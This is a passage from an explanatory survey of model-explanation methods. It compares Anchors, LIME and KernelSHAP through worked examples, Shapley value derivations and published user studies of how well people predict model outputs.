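They set B to 10, ε to 0.1, δ to 0.05 and τ to 0.95, and left the effect of these choices to future work. Each explanation took from a few seconds to a few minutes. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing earlier rules. *ReasonX* found that raising the confidence threshold made the anchors longer and lowered their coverage. ReasonX's rules were longer on average than those of Anchors, but they had higher precision and coverage and were 10 to 100 times faster to compute.

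In principle the search always succeeds, because a rule that fixes every part of the input has a precision of 1. In practice it can fail on tables. Alibi's *Anchors*, a software library's documentation page, explains that the algorithm sorts numbers into bands, so even a rule with every condition may miss the precision threshold. The library then returns the failed rule with the highest coverage. It also calls the tolerance "tau" instead of the original paper's ε, which matters when reporting settings.

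### "Not bad" as a rule

The invented sentiment model from the earlier LIME example gives "This is not bad." a 0.9 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.2 with "not" alone, 0.1 with "bad" alone and 0.4 with neither. With a cutoff of 0.5, only the full sentence is labeled positive. If each word outside a rule has a one-half chance of being kept, the rules score as follows.

| Rule | Equally likely copies that satisfy it | Precision | Coverage |
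|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | all four | 1/4 | 1 |
| "not" | "not" with "bad", "not" alone | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "bad" | "not" with "bad", "bad" alone | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "not" and "bad" | "not" with "bad" | 1 | 1/4 |

The empty rule and the two one-word rules fall below 0.95, so the anchor is "not" and "bad" together. A search that kept one rule at a time would face a tie in the first round that no amount of sampling could break, so it needs the tolerance ε.

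Unlike LIME's weights, the anchor does not suggest that "bad" is a positive word. But it does not prove that "not" and "bad" interact. Suppose another model gave 0.6 with both words, 0.4 with only one and 0.2 with neither. Each word would add 0.2, which LIME would report exactly, but the anchor would still be "not" and "bad". An anchor shows that some conditions are enough for the label, but not how close the output is to the decision threshold or what happens when a condition fails.

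Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) found in *A Sea of Words* that the official code, by default, replaces each free word with a placeholder with probability one half. The 2018 paper instead describes inserting similar words. Under the default, a rule of k words has a coverage of 1/2ᵏ, so "not bad" and "the film" both get 1/4, however often each occurs in real reviews. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) accordingly treats maximising coverage as the same thing as choosing the shortest rule, and the default code does minimise length.

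Removing each occurrence of a word independently can also leave a necessary word out of the anchor. Lopardo and colleagues used a model that labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". If "very" occurs four times, a copy loses all four with probability 1/16, or 6.25%, which is above the 5% allowance, so the anchor must include both words. With a fifth "very", the probability falls to 1/32, or 3.1%, and "good" alone becomes a valid anchor with a precision of 96.9%. When they ran the official code 100 times on each version of the review, "very" mostly disappeared from the anchor once it occurred five times. LIME avoids this problem because it removes all occurrences of a word together.

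They also found that when the classifier is confident about a review, many short rules pass the threshold and the code picks one more or less at random. For a logistic model of Yelp reviews, they compared each anchor with an equally long list of the model's most influential words, using Jaccard similarity (the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists). The average was 0.35 over all positive reviews and 0.80 over those with a predicted probability below 0.75. A researcher who runs the default code as a baseline on confidently classified reviews is therefore comparing against a partly arbitrary choice of words.

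### Simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues first compared Anchors with LIME on three tabular datasets, used to predict whether people earn over $50,000, whether they are re-arrested after prison, and whether their loans go bad. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression, an ensemble of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network. They generated explanations for validation inputs, and a simulated user applied each explanation to the whole test set to predict the model's outputs. In this experiment, precision is the share of the user's predictions that are right, and coverage is the share of the test set for which the user makes a prediction.

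With an anchor, the user made a prediction whenever the rule applied. For LIME, the researchers simulated two users. The naive one applied the weights to every test input. The other made a prediction only when the surrogate's probability exceeded a threshold, which the researchers tuned on the test set until the user's precision matched that of Anchors. All figures are percentages.

| Data and black box | Precision, Anchors | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, Anchors | Coverage, tuned LIME |
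|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income, trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Income, network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Re-arrest, logistic | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Re-arrest, trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Re-arrest, network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Loans, logistic | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Loans, trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
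| Loans, network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

The precision columns compare a user who answers selectively with one who always answers. On income with logistic regression, the naive LIME user gets 81 of 100 people right. The user with an anchor makes a prediction for only about 11 and gets about 10 right. The paper also does not report how well a user would do by always guessing the model's more common output, which makes the 81% hard to judge.

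The coverage columns are more informative because they compare the methods at equal precision. LIME has higher coverage in five of the nine cases, including all three on income, and Anchors has higher coverage in the other four, including all three on loans. Ribeiro and colleagues saw no clear winner. They also noted that a real user could not tune the thresholds, which ranged from 67% to 91%, because that required the test results. This supports their original complaint about LIME, since its weights were often enough to make reliable predictions for more people than an anchor covered, but the user could not tell which people those were.

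The workshop paper had reported a clearer advantage for the forerunner of Anchors, which was more precise than LIME at every level of coverage on data about income and hospital readmission. However, that test applied LIME to inputs within a certain distance of the original, and in 2018 the same researchers found that distance thresholds gave LIME strictly worse results than probability thresholds. They had also conceded in 2016 that the data suited rules, since two rules covered 65% of the income data and 81% of the readmission data.

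A single anchor usually covers few inputs, so the Anchors paper adapts submodular pick to choose anchors that together cover as many validation inputs as possible. For the boosted trees predicting re-arrest, one randomly chosen anchor covered 4.8% of the test set on average, while ten selected anchors covered about half. When the tuned LIME user and the Anchors user both received selected explanations, the Anchors user had higher coverage.

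### Twenty-six students

The user study involved 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For the income and re-arrest data, each student looked through ten predictions without explanations and then predicted the model's output for ten new people. They did this again after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing two. Each student used LIME for one dataset and Anchors for the other. For each of two photographs, students also predicted a model's answers to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations, which came from LIME for one photograph and Anchors for the other. LIME's explanations had at most five terms, and the anchors had one to five conditions.

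The researchers asked students to make a prediction only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Coverage here has a third meaning, the share of questions a student answered, and precision is the share of those answers that were correct. Multiplying the two gives the share of all questions that students got right, and subtracting that from coverage gives the share they got wrong. Both results are approximate because the published precision appears to be an average over students. All values in the table below are percentages except the time.

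| Test and explanations seen | Precision | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, none | 54.8 | 79.6 | 44 | 36 | 29.8 |
| Income, one LIME | 68.3 | 89.2 | 61 | 28 | 28.5 |
| Income, one anchor | 100.0 | 43.1 | 43 | 0 | 13.0 |
| Income, two LIME | 89.9 | 78.5 | 71 | 8 | 37.8 |
| Income, two anchors | 87.4 | 62.3 | 54 | 8 | 10.5 |
| Re-arrest, none | 83.1 | 63.5 | 53 | 11 | 35.7 |
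| Re-arrest, one LIME | 98.1 | 55.4 | 54 | 1 | 24.6 |
| Re-arrest, one anchor | 97.8 | 24.6 | 24 | 1 | 14.4 |
| Re-arrest, two LIME | 72.9 | 63.1 | 46 | 17 | 24.4 |
| Re-arrest, two anchors | 95.8 | 45.4 | 43 | 2 | 19.2 |
| Photograph 1, none | 61.5 | 39.8 | 24 | 15 | 18.7 |
| Photograph 1, LIME | 57.5 | 71.5 | 41 | 30 | 8.6 |
| Photograph 1, anchor | 93.0 | 31.9 | 30 | 2 | 5.4 |
| Photograph 2, none | 68.4 | 30.8 | 21 | 10 | 13.9 |
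| Photograph 2, LIME | 76.3 | 54.2 | 41 | 13 | 11.1 |
| Photograph 2, anchor | 98.9 | 27.3 | 27 | 0 | 3.7 |

Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that anchors let people predict a model's behavior more precisely and with less effort. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors and 24 thought anchors made them more precise. The other two thought they were more precise with LIME, but they were not. Students were also faster with anchors in every comparison. Checking a few conditions is quicker than adding up weights, but students with anchors also chose "I don't know" more often, which is quicker too.

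The result is less one-sided when right and wrong answers are counted as shares of all cases. After seeing one explanation on the income task, students with LIME got about 61% of cases right, compared with 43% for students with an anchor. But students with LIME were also confidently wrong in about 28% of cases, while students with an anchor were confidently wrong in none. With no explanation, students had got 44% right and 36% wrong, so one anchor eliminated the wrong answers while barely changing the share of right ones.

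Which of these is better depends on how much a wrong answer matters. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and "I don't know" scores zero. After one explanation on the income data, Anchors scores higher than LIME if c is above about 0.63, and lower if c is below that. A loan officer who can pass doubtful cases to a colleague would probably prefer the anchor. One who has to decide every case might be better off with LIME, but we can't tell from this study, because it didn't measure how students with anchors would have done on the questions they skipped. A later study required its users to answer every question.

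Which method did better also varied between the tests. After one explanation on re-arrest, the two groups had almost the same precision, but students with LIME answered more than twice as many questions. After two explanations on income, students with LIME had higher precision and coverage. Anchors did clearly better after two explanations on re-arrest, where students with LIME got about 17% of cases wrong, and on the first photograph, where students with LIME were less precise than they had been with no explanation. For the tabular data, 13 students answered ten questions in each condition, so each percentage is based on about 130 questions and some of these reversals may be due to chance.

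Two figures are also hard to reconcile with students simply following the rules. Anchors covered between 7.6% and 10.7% of the income test set on average in the simulation, but students who had seen one anchor answered 43.1% of the income questions. Either they saw unusually broad anchors or they answered questions the rule did not cover, and the paper does not report which. After a second anchor, their precision on income fell to 87.4%, below the 95% the rules were meant to guarantee. Knowing where a rule applied seems to have made students more cautious, though they seem to have sometimes answered outside it anyway.

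### Long rules, empty rules and rules that conflict

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that anchors can become too specific. In their example, the income model gives a man a 0.57 probability of earning over $50,000, which is so close to the decision boundary that almost any change reverses the prediction. The anchor therefore needs nine conditions. It covers only people who are American, white, male, married, aged 28 to 37, high-school graduates and in blue-collar jobs, and who also match him on relationship and capital losses. It applies to few other people and shows little about the model except that the boundary is near. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that LIME's weights may be more useful in such a case, although readers could still apply them to the wrong people.

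The opposite failure, an anchor with no conditions, occurs with unbalanced data. If a bank's model refuses 96% of applicants, this empty rule has a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 1 for anyone the model refuses. An applicant who asks why the bank refused the loan would learn only that it refuses nearly everyone. According to Alibi's documentation, empty anchors are typical of very imbalanced datasets.

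They also acknowledged that two anchors with different predictions can apply to the same person, but thought this unlikely because anchors are precise and submodular pick favours rules with little overlap. Precise anchors can still conflict. If two rules each cover 1,000 applicants and 50 applicants satisfy both, the rule that is wrong about those 50 can still have a precision of 95%. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* reran the tabular set-ups with four kinds of model and found conflicting anchors in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Among pairs of anchors with different predictions, the share in conflict ranged from 0.25% for random forests on re-arrest to 9.38% for logistic regression on loans. These figures count a pair as conflicting if any logically possible input satisfies both rules, and they cover all the anchors, not a set chosen by submodular pick,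 so they show that conflicts exist but not how often a user would meet one. The longest anchors in the rerun had between 12 and 17 conditions.

The researchers warned that pasting one photograph over another prevents comparisons between the explanations of different images. They also left open how to explain a complex output, such as a whole translated sentence rather than the presence of one word in it.

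A more basic objection is that a precision of 95% permits exceptions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows the set of models that could have produced it to a less complex set, meaning one less able to fit random labels. They prove that anchors are informative about decision trees only if the trees' depth is limited. A very deep tree can isolate any finite list of applicants in tiny branches and give each of them the opposite output, while the rule keeps its 95% precision over everyone else. This standard is demanding, and the rule still gives the correct output for about 95% of applicants drawn at random from D who satisfy it. But an applicant who satisfies the rule can't tell from the anchor whether they are one of the exceptions.

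## KernelSHAP and its comparison with LIME

LIME's explanations depend on a kernel width that someone has to choose. In the "not bad" example, changing only the kernel doubled the weight of "bad". In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee set out to derive the kernel from properties that an attribution should have. Their method, KernelSHAP, fits a linear surrogate much as LIME does, but the surrogate's weights are Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley introduced these in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had the idea of applying them to models before Lundberg and Lee, in 2010, according to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for computing Shapley values.

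### Averaging over orders

An explainer could start with neither "not" nor "bad" and add them back one at a time, querying the black box after each addition. A word's marginal contribution is the change in output when it is added, which depends on the words already present. Its Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders, of which there are two for the invented sentiment model.

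| Order | Contribution of "not" | Contribution of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| "bad", then "not" | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Both orders start at 0.4, the output with neither word, and end at 0.9. The contributions in each row therefore add up to 0.5, and so do the averages.

Like LIME's weights, the averages do not show the interaction between "not" and "bad". Adding "bad" first lowers the probability, but adding it after "not" raises it.

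For M features, let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that leave out i

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before i. An exact calculation needs v for every possible set of features, which is 4 sets for two words but more than a million for 20.

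### From orders to a regression

Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction with a surrogate of the same form:

g(z′) = φ_0 + φ_1 z′_1 + … + φ_M z′_M

As in LIME, z′ marks which features are present. Lundberg and Lee then worked out which choices in LIME's objective would make the fitted weights equal to the Shapley values. The loss has to be the weighted squared error, there must be no penalty for complexity, and the kernel for a copy with s features present has to be

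π(s) = (M − 1) / (C(M, s) · s · (M − s))

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M.

At s = 0 and s = M, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. Any error on those two copies would make the loss infinite, so the surrogate has to match the black box exactly on both. This sets φ_0 to the black box's output with no features present and makes the surrogate's other weights add up to the prediction minus φ_0. Software can impose both conditions by substitution to avoid calculating with infinite weights.

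In the two-word case, φ_0 is 0.4 and the two weights must add up to 0.5. If "not" has weight a, "bad" has weight 0.5 − a. The two remaining copies have one word each and a kernel weight of 1/(2 · 1 · 1) = 0.5, so the regression minimises

0.5 (0.2 − 0.4 − a)² + 0.5 (0.1 − 0.4 − (0.5 − a))² = 0.5 (a + 0.2)² + 0.5 (a − 0.8)²

The minimum is at a = 0.3, halfway between −0.2 and 0.8, the two marginal contributions of "not" in the table above. This leaves 0.2 for "bad". Least squares finds the mean of the two contributions, which is why a regression can compute an average over orders.

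With more features, the kernel is quite different from LIME's. For a ten-word text, a copy that keeps one word and a copy that keeps nine each get a weight of 0.1, while a copy that keeps five gets 0.0014. LIME would give the one-word copy the lowest weight of the three because it is furthest from the original. The Shapley kernel is symmetric because a word is as likely to come last in a random order as first.

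This affects what the surrogate is useful for. The table compares KernelSHAP's surrogate, g = 0.4 + 0.3 · not + 0.2 · bad, with the LIME surrogate from the earlier example.

| Words present | Black box | LIME, kernel weights | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| "not" alone | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| "bad" alone | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| neither | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

KernelSHAP is exact for the full sentence and for the copy with neither word, but wrong by 0.5 on the two copies with one word deleted. LIME's surrogate is much more accurate on those two copies. A comparison that scores explainers by local fidelity will therefore tend to favour LIME, while one that checks whether the attributions add up to the prediction will favour KernelSHAP.

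### Three properties and a missing fourth

Lundberg and Lee justified the Shapley values by three properties. Local accuracy requires φ_0 and the attributions to add up to the black box's output for the original input. LIME's surrogate violates this in the table, where it gives 0.8 instead of 0.9. Missingness requires a feature absent from the original input to get an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that if a feature's marginal contribution is at least as large in a second model as in the first, whatever other features are present, its attribution in the second model is not smaller.

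Lundberg and Lee's first theorem states that among surrogates of this form, only the one with Shapley values has all three properties. They relied on a result that Peyton Young proved for games in 1985, but Young's proof also needs symmetry, the requirement that two features with identical marginal contributions get equal attributions. Lundberg and Lee wrongly considered this requirement redundant. As a counterexample, suppose an explainer always adds "bad" first and "not" second, and credits each word with its marginal contribution in that order. "Bad" gets −0.3 and "not" gets 0.8, which add up to 0.5 as required. The rule is also consistent, because a marginal contribution that is larger in every situation is larger in this one too.

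Van Batenburg's (2025) bachelor thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a formal counterexample. The model outputs 3 when two features are present, 1 when only one of them is, and 0 otherwise. Crediting the features in a fixed order gives them 2 and 1 although they are interchangeable, while their Shapley values are 1.5 each. Van Batenburg also found that the theorem's printed formula can violate local accuracy. When two features are present and a third is missing from the original input, the formula's attributions can add up to 1 although the output rises by 2. The thesis proves a corrected theorem that uses the usual Shapley weights and also requires symmetry among the features that are present.

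Treating all orders alike is debatable. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* shows that any weighted average over orders satisfies the original three properties. In its hypothetical example, an analyst estimates a health worker's probability of having COVID-19 from a cough check, a temperature reading and a swab test. Finding a fever raises the estimate by 10 percentage points before the positive swab, but only by 3 or 5 points after it. The average over all six orders is 7.2 points. Since people rarely take a swab before checking for fever, an analyst might prefer to count only the orders with the swab last, which would credit fever with the full 10 points.

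Equal weights are a sensible default for someone without such knowledge. The theorem also assumes a given v, as Sarpong and Commey state, and this condition matters more in practice. The theorem does not determine what the output should be when a feature is absent, so two researchers who define absence differently will get different Shapley values for the same prediction.

### The 2017 experiments

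Lundberg and Lee first tested how many queries KernelSHAP needs. They used two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100, and explained a single input for each. They repeated each estimate 200 times at every sample size and plotted the spread for one feature. KernelSHAP gave more accurate estimates with fewer queries than Shapley sampling, an older method that draws random feature orders and estimates each feature's value separately. KernelSHAP fits all the weights at once, so every query helps to estimate all of them. LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values.

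Comparing KernelSHAP with Shapley sampling is fair because both estimate Shapley values. LIME was not designed to estimate them, so its distance from them is not an error. Lundberg and Lee ran the open-source version of LIME, but the paper's main text does not give the kernel width. They fitted KernelSHAP with a form of the Lasso, although their theorem assumes no penalty, and reported that this kind of regularisation improved the estimates. The regularisation probably helped most on the tree that left 97 of its features unused.

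Later work supports using KernelSHAP to estimate Shapley values. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on sampling approximations, notes that KernelSHAP's estimates converge to the exact values as the sample grows. *PolySHAP* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark that ranked KernelSHAP among the four most accurate estimators, and reports smaller errors for its own method, which adds feature interactions to the regression.

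The second set of experiments compared explanations with human judgement. Lundberg and Lee described two simple models to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to divide each model's output among its inputs. In the first model, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. Thirty people divided the score of 2. In the second, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and earned $5 together, because only the best result counted. Fifty-two people divided the money.

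Each symptom has a Shapley value of 1, the average of the 5 it adds when it comes first and the 3 it subtracts when it comes second. The three men's values are $3, $2 and $0. Lundberg and Lee took the most common human answer in each case and found that it agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an explainer for neural networks.

LIME's result for the sickness score depends on its kernel. If LIME weights all four combinations of symptoms equally, it gives each symptom +1, which is the Shapley value. With the kernel weights from the "not bad" example (1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2), it gives each symptom −0.6. The negative weight is a reasonable description of the model near this patient, whose score would rise from 2 to 5 if either symptom went away. The main text gives no LIME settings for these two studies, so a reader can't tell how much of LIME's disagreement with people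 came from the kernel.

The task also suited SHAP. People who divide a total produce shares that add up to it. SHAP's values also add up to the total they explain, a property called local accuracy, but LIME's weights need not. One of the paper's reviewers objected that the examples were "chosen to favor SHAP" and offered one that might not favor it (NeurIPS, 2017). In that example, part of an image network detects a pattern and outputs zero because the pattern is absent. A person might say that no pixel mattered, while SHAP could give positive values to the pixels that resemble the pattern and negative values to the others.

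Agreement with people is normally a test of plausibility. Here it tests slightly more, because the participants knew the whole model and could not be wrong about what it did. But knowing that fever and a cough together score 2 does not determine how to divide the 2 between them. The study measured which division people find natural, and the paper reports only the most common answer, without the share of participants who gave it.

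A third experiment came closer to testing faithfulness, because it measured how a model's output changed. Lundberg and Lee used each explainer to choose which pixels to remove from an image of an 8 so that a digit-recognition network would classify it as a 3. They masked 20% of the pixels in each of 20 random images and recorded the change in the log odds of the two digits. They concluded that explainers did better when they estimated the Shapley values more accurately.

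KernelSHAP and LIME each used 50,000 samples in this test, and LIME treated every pixel as a separate patch to improve its performance. The submitted version had left out LIME, and the same reviewer asked for it, noting that the two methods differed, as far as the reviewer could tell, only in their kernels. Running KernelSHAP's code with LIME's kernel would have shown the kernel's effect directly. The published test is modest evidence for KernelSHAP over LIME, because it used 20 images and the kernel width is not stated.

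### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as a conditional expectation, the average output over inputs that share the known values in S. To compute it, they assumed that the features are independent and filled in the absent ones with values from their overall distribution. Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee themselves, pointed out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that this procedure computes a different quantity from the one defined.

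Researchers call the results conditional and marginal Shapley values, or sometimes observational and interventional ones. The two are equal when the features are independent. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows how they differ for a model that outputs the value of one of two correlated features and ignores the other.

Suppose a bank's model outputs 1 (refuse) if an applicant has missed a payment and 0 otherwise. The model does not use overdrafts. Half of all applicants have missed a payment, and 80% of those have an overdraft, compared with 20% of the rest. The applicant in question has both a missed payment and an overdraft.

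| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with only the missed payment known | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only the overdraft known | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the missed payment | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Shapley value of the overdraft | 0 | 0.15 |

The only difference is in the third row. Marginal filling draws the payment history independently of the overdraft, so the average output stays at 0.5. Conditional filling draws it from applicants with an overdraft, 80% of whom have missed a payment, so the average output rises to 0.8. The overdraft then gets an attribution of 0.5 · (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15, although the model never uses it. If overdrafts and missed payments always occurred together, each would get 0.25.

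Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) concluded in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that marginal filling is the right way to drop a feature. They argued that the SHAP software was correct where it departed from its own theory, and that attempts to make it follow the theory were making it worse.

Marginal filling is criticised for querying the model on unrealistic inputs. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes that some feature combinations may be physically impossible, and *shapr* warns of misleading conclusions when features are strongly dependent. Conditional filling avoids such inputs but requires an estimate of the dependence between features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers this extra modelling a serious issue in itself, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds conditional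 values highly sensitive to sparse data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes marginal values as much simpler to estimate.

Chen and colleagues argued that the choice should depend on the purpose, and supported this with two tests that favored different options. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loan data, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because the marginal value of a feature in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log odds change when the feature is replaced with its average.

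The second test used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. For a sparse linear model fitted to these data, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one. A biologist looking for genes to study may want credit to spread to correlated genes that the model happened to leave out, but an applicant who wants to know what the bank's model used would not want credit to go to features it left out.

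Conditional values may still help audit a model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using a survey of 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, yet it received credit under conditional filling because it correlates with the inputs. The same effect could expose a lending model that relies on a protected characteristic through other columns.

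Current papers differ on which version of SHAP is the default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while Sarpong and Commey describe KernelSHAP as marginal by default. A paper that lists "SHAP" as a baseline therefore needs to state which version was computed and which data were used to fill in absent features. In the loan example, a new explainer that attributes nothing to the overdraft would match one version of SHAP and contradict the other.

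## A user study that tested LIME and Anchors on equal terms

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) required participants to answer every question, whereas students in the 2018 Anchors study could skip any they were unsure about. They tested LIME, Anchors and three other kinds of explanation on the same inputs, and found a clear benefit from LIME on tabular data and no reliable benefit from Anchors. But the study was small and does not show that LIME is better than Anchors.

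### Forward and counterfactual tests

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output for a given input. In LIME's first user studies, participants had to choose between two classifiers or spot a flaw in one, and neither task required them to predict an output.

In a forward test, a person studies examples of the model's behaviour and then predicts its output for new inputs. A loan officer, for instance, might read past decisions with their explanations and then predict the model's decisions on new applications. In a counterfactual test, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicts the output for an altered version of that input. The officer might read an explanation of why the model refused an applicant, then predict whether it would still refuse if the applicant had half the debt.

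In Hase and Bansal's forward test, students studied 16 inputs with their true labels and the model's outputs, then predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 other inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same test inputs again. They could not look at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the model's outputs for altered versions of up to 32 inputs, first without explanations of the originals and then with them. Each alteration changed one to three values in a table row, or generally up to five words in a review. Both tests measure the effect of an explanation as the student's accuracy in the second round minus their accuracy in the first.

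### Four errors the design prevents

The first precaution was to test students on inputs that had not been explained to them. Many explanations reveal the output they explain, so people tested on the explained input can copy the answer. LIME's explanations, as the students saw them, included a predicted probability, and an anchor includes the prediction that its conditions lead to. According to Hase and Bansal, three studies from 2018 and 2019 had used the same inputs for explanation and testing.

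The round without explanations measures how much people can predict from examples and general knowledge. Students got 70.7% of the tabular questions right before they saw any explanation. If they had scored 75% afterward, researchers who compared that score with the 50% expected from guessing would have credited the explanations with 25 points instead of about 4.

The researchers also balanced the inputs by whether the model was right. Their tabular model was right about 83.5% of the time, so on ordinary data a student who knew the true answers could match its output that often without understanding it. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions for each class, giving the true answer matches the model only 50% of the time. In the counterfactual test, each altered input also had a 50% chance of keeping its original output. However, the model gets half of the balanced inputs wrong,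 compared with about one in six normally, so the scores don't show how well people would predict it in everyday use.

Finally, students had to answer every question, so a narrow rule could not score well just by being correct on the few inputs it covers.

No group took both rounds without explanations, so students might have improved just from studying the examples again and seeing the questions twice. However, average accuracy on the forward test fell slightly with three of the five methods, so practice probably did not help much.

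### Five kinds of explanation

The text task used 10,662 excerpts from film reviews, which a recurrent neural network labelled as positive or negative with 80.9% accuracy. The tabular task used the income data from the Anchors study and a small network of the same design. Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME gave five features with their weights, along with the intercept and the predicted output.
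- Anchors gave a rule, found with the settings of the original paper.
- The prototype method showed the most similar known case and up to six features that mattered to the match.
- The decision-boundary method showed a series of small edits that led to an input with the opposite output.
- The composite combined all four.

The prototype method is a neural network that explains its own predictions. Unlike LIME and Anchors, it can't explain an existing black-box model, so its results are not directly comparable with theirs.

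The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal excluded two who did badly on a screening test and one who finished suspiciously fast, which left 29 students and 2,166 answers. Ten students came back for a second test with a different dataset and method, for a total of 39 tests across ten combinations of data and method.

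### Where accuracy rose

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns combine forward and counterfactual tests, and the last two combine text and tabular data.

| | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
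| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 intervals exclude zero. LIME raised accuracy on tabular data from 70.7% to 82.0%, and the prototype method raised it on counterfactual tests from 63.1% to 72.7%. Even if no explanation had any effect, one of 20 intervals would exclude zero on average. Hase and Bansal concluded that LIME helped with both forward and counterfactual tests on tabular data, but the published figure combines the two, so most of the gain could have come from one of them.

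Every interval for Anchors includes zero, but anchors may still be useful, since the interval for tabular data runs from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 13.6. The results also don't show that LIME is better. LIME's gain on tabular data was 6.2 points larger, but the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points, assuming the two estimates are independent. On counterfactual tests, the estimate for Anchors is slightly higher than LIME's.

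The intervals are wide because each combination of data and method had only a few students, sometimes as few as three. Hase and Bansal calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling both the students and the questions. Resampling so few students can make intervals too narrow, and Hase and Bansal themselves advised caution.

Neither LIME nor Anchors helped much with text, and one of the paper's examples shows how both can fail. The model rated the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Its rating became negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". The anchor was the word "bittersweet", so the rule did not apply to the altered sentence. LIME gave five words weights smaller than 0.04 each, on top of an intercept of 0.91. Removing all three replaced words would change the surrogate's output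 by less than 0.12, so a student who trusted LIME would have expected the sentence to stay positive. After seeing explanations from the different methods, students got this question right in 7 of 13 cases, and no method improved on the first round.

### Ratings did not predict accuracy

The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". LIME had the highest average rating for both text (4.8) and tables (5.4), although it raised accuracy on text by only one point. The composite came second on tables (5.1), where it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Anchors averaged 3.9 on text and 5.0 on tables.

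Hase and Bansal also checked whether students who rated an explanation higher were more likely to answer the matching counterfactual question correctly. Moving from a rating of 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for tables. A weak relationship is possible, but these ratings were a poor substitute for testing what students could predict. The same caution applies to the 2018 study's finding that most students said they preferred anchors.

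### Why the 2018 result looked different

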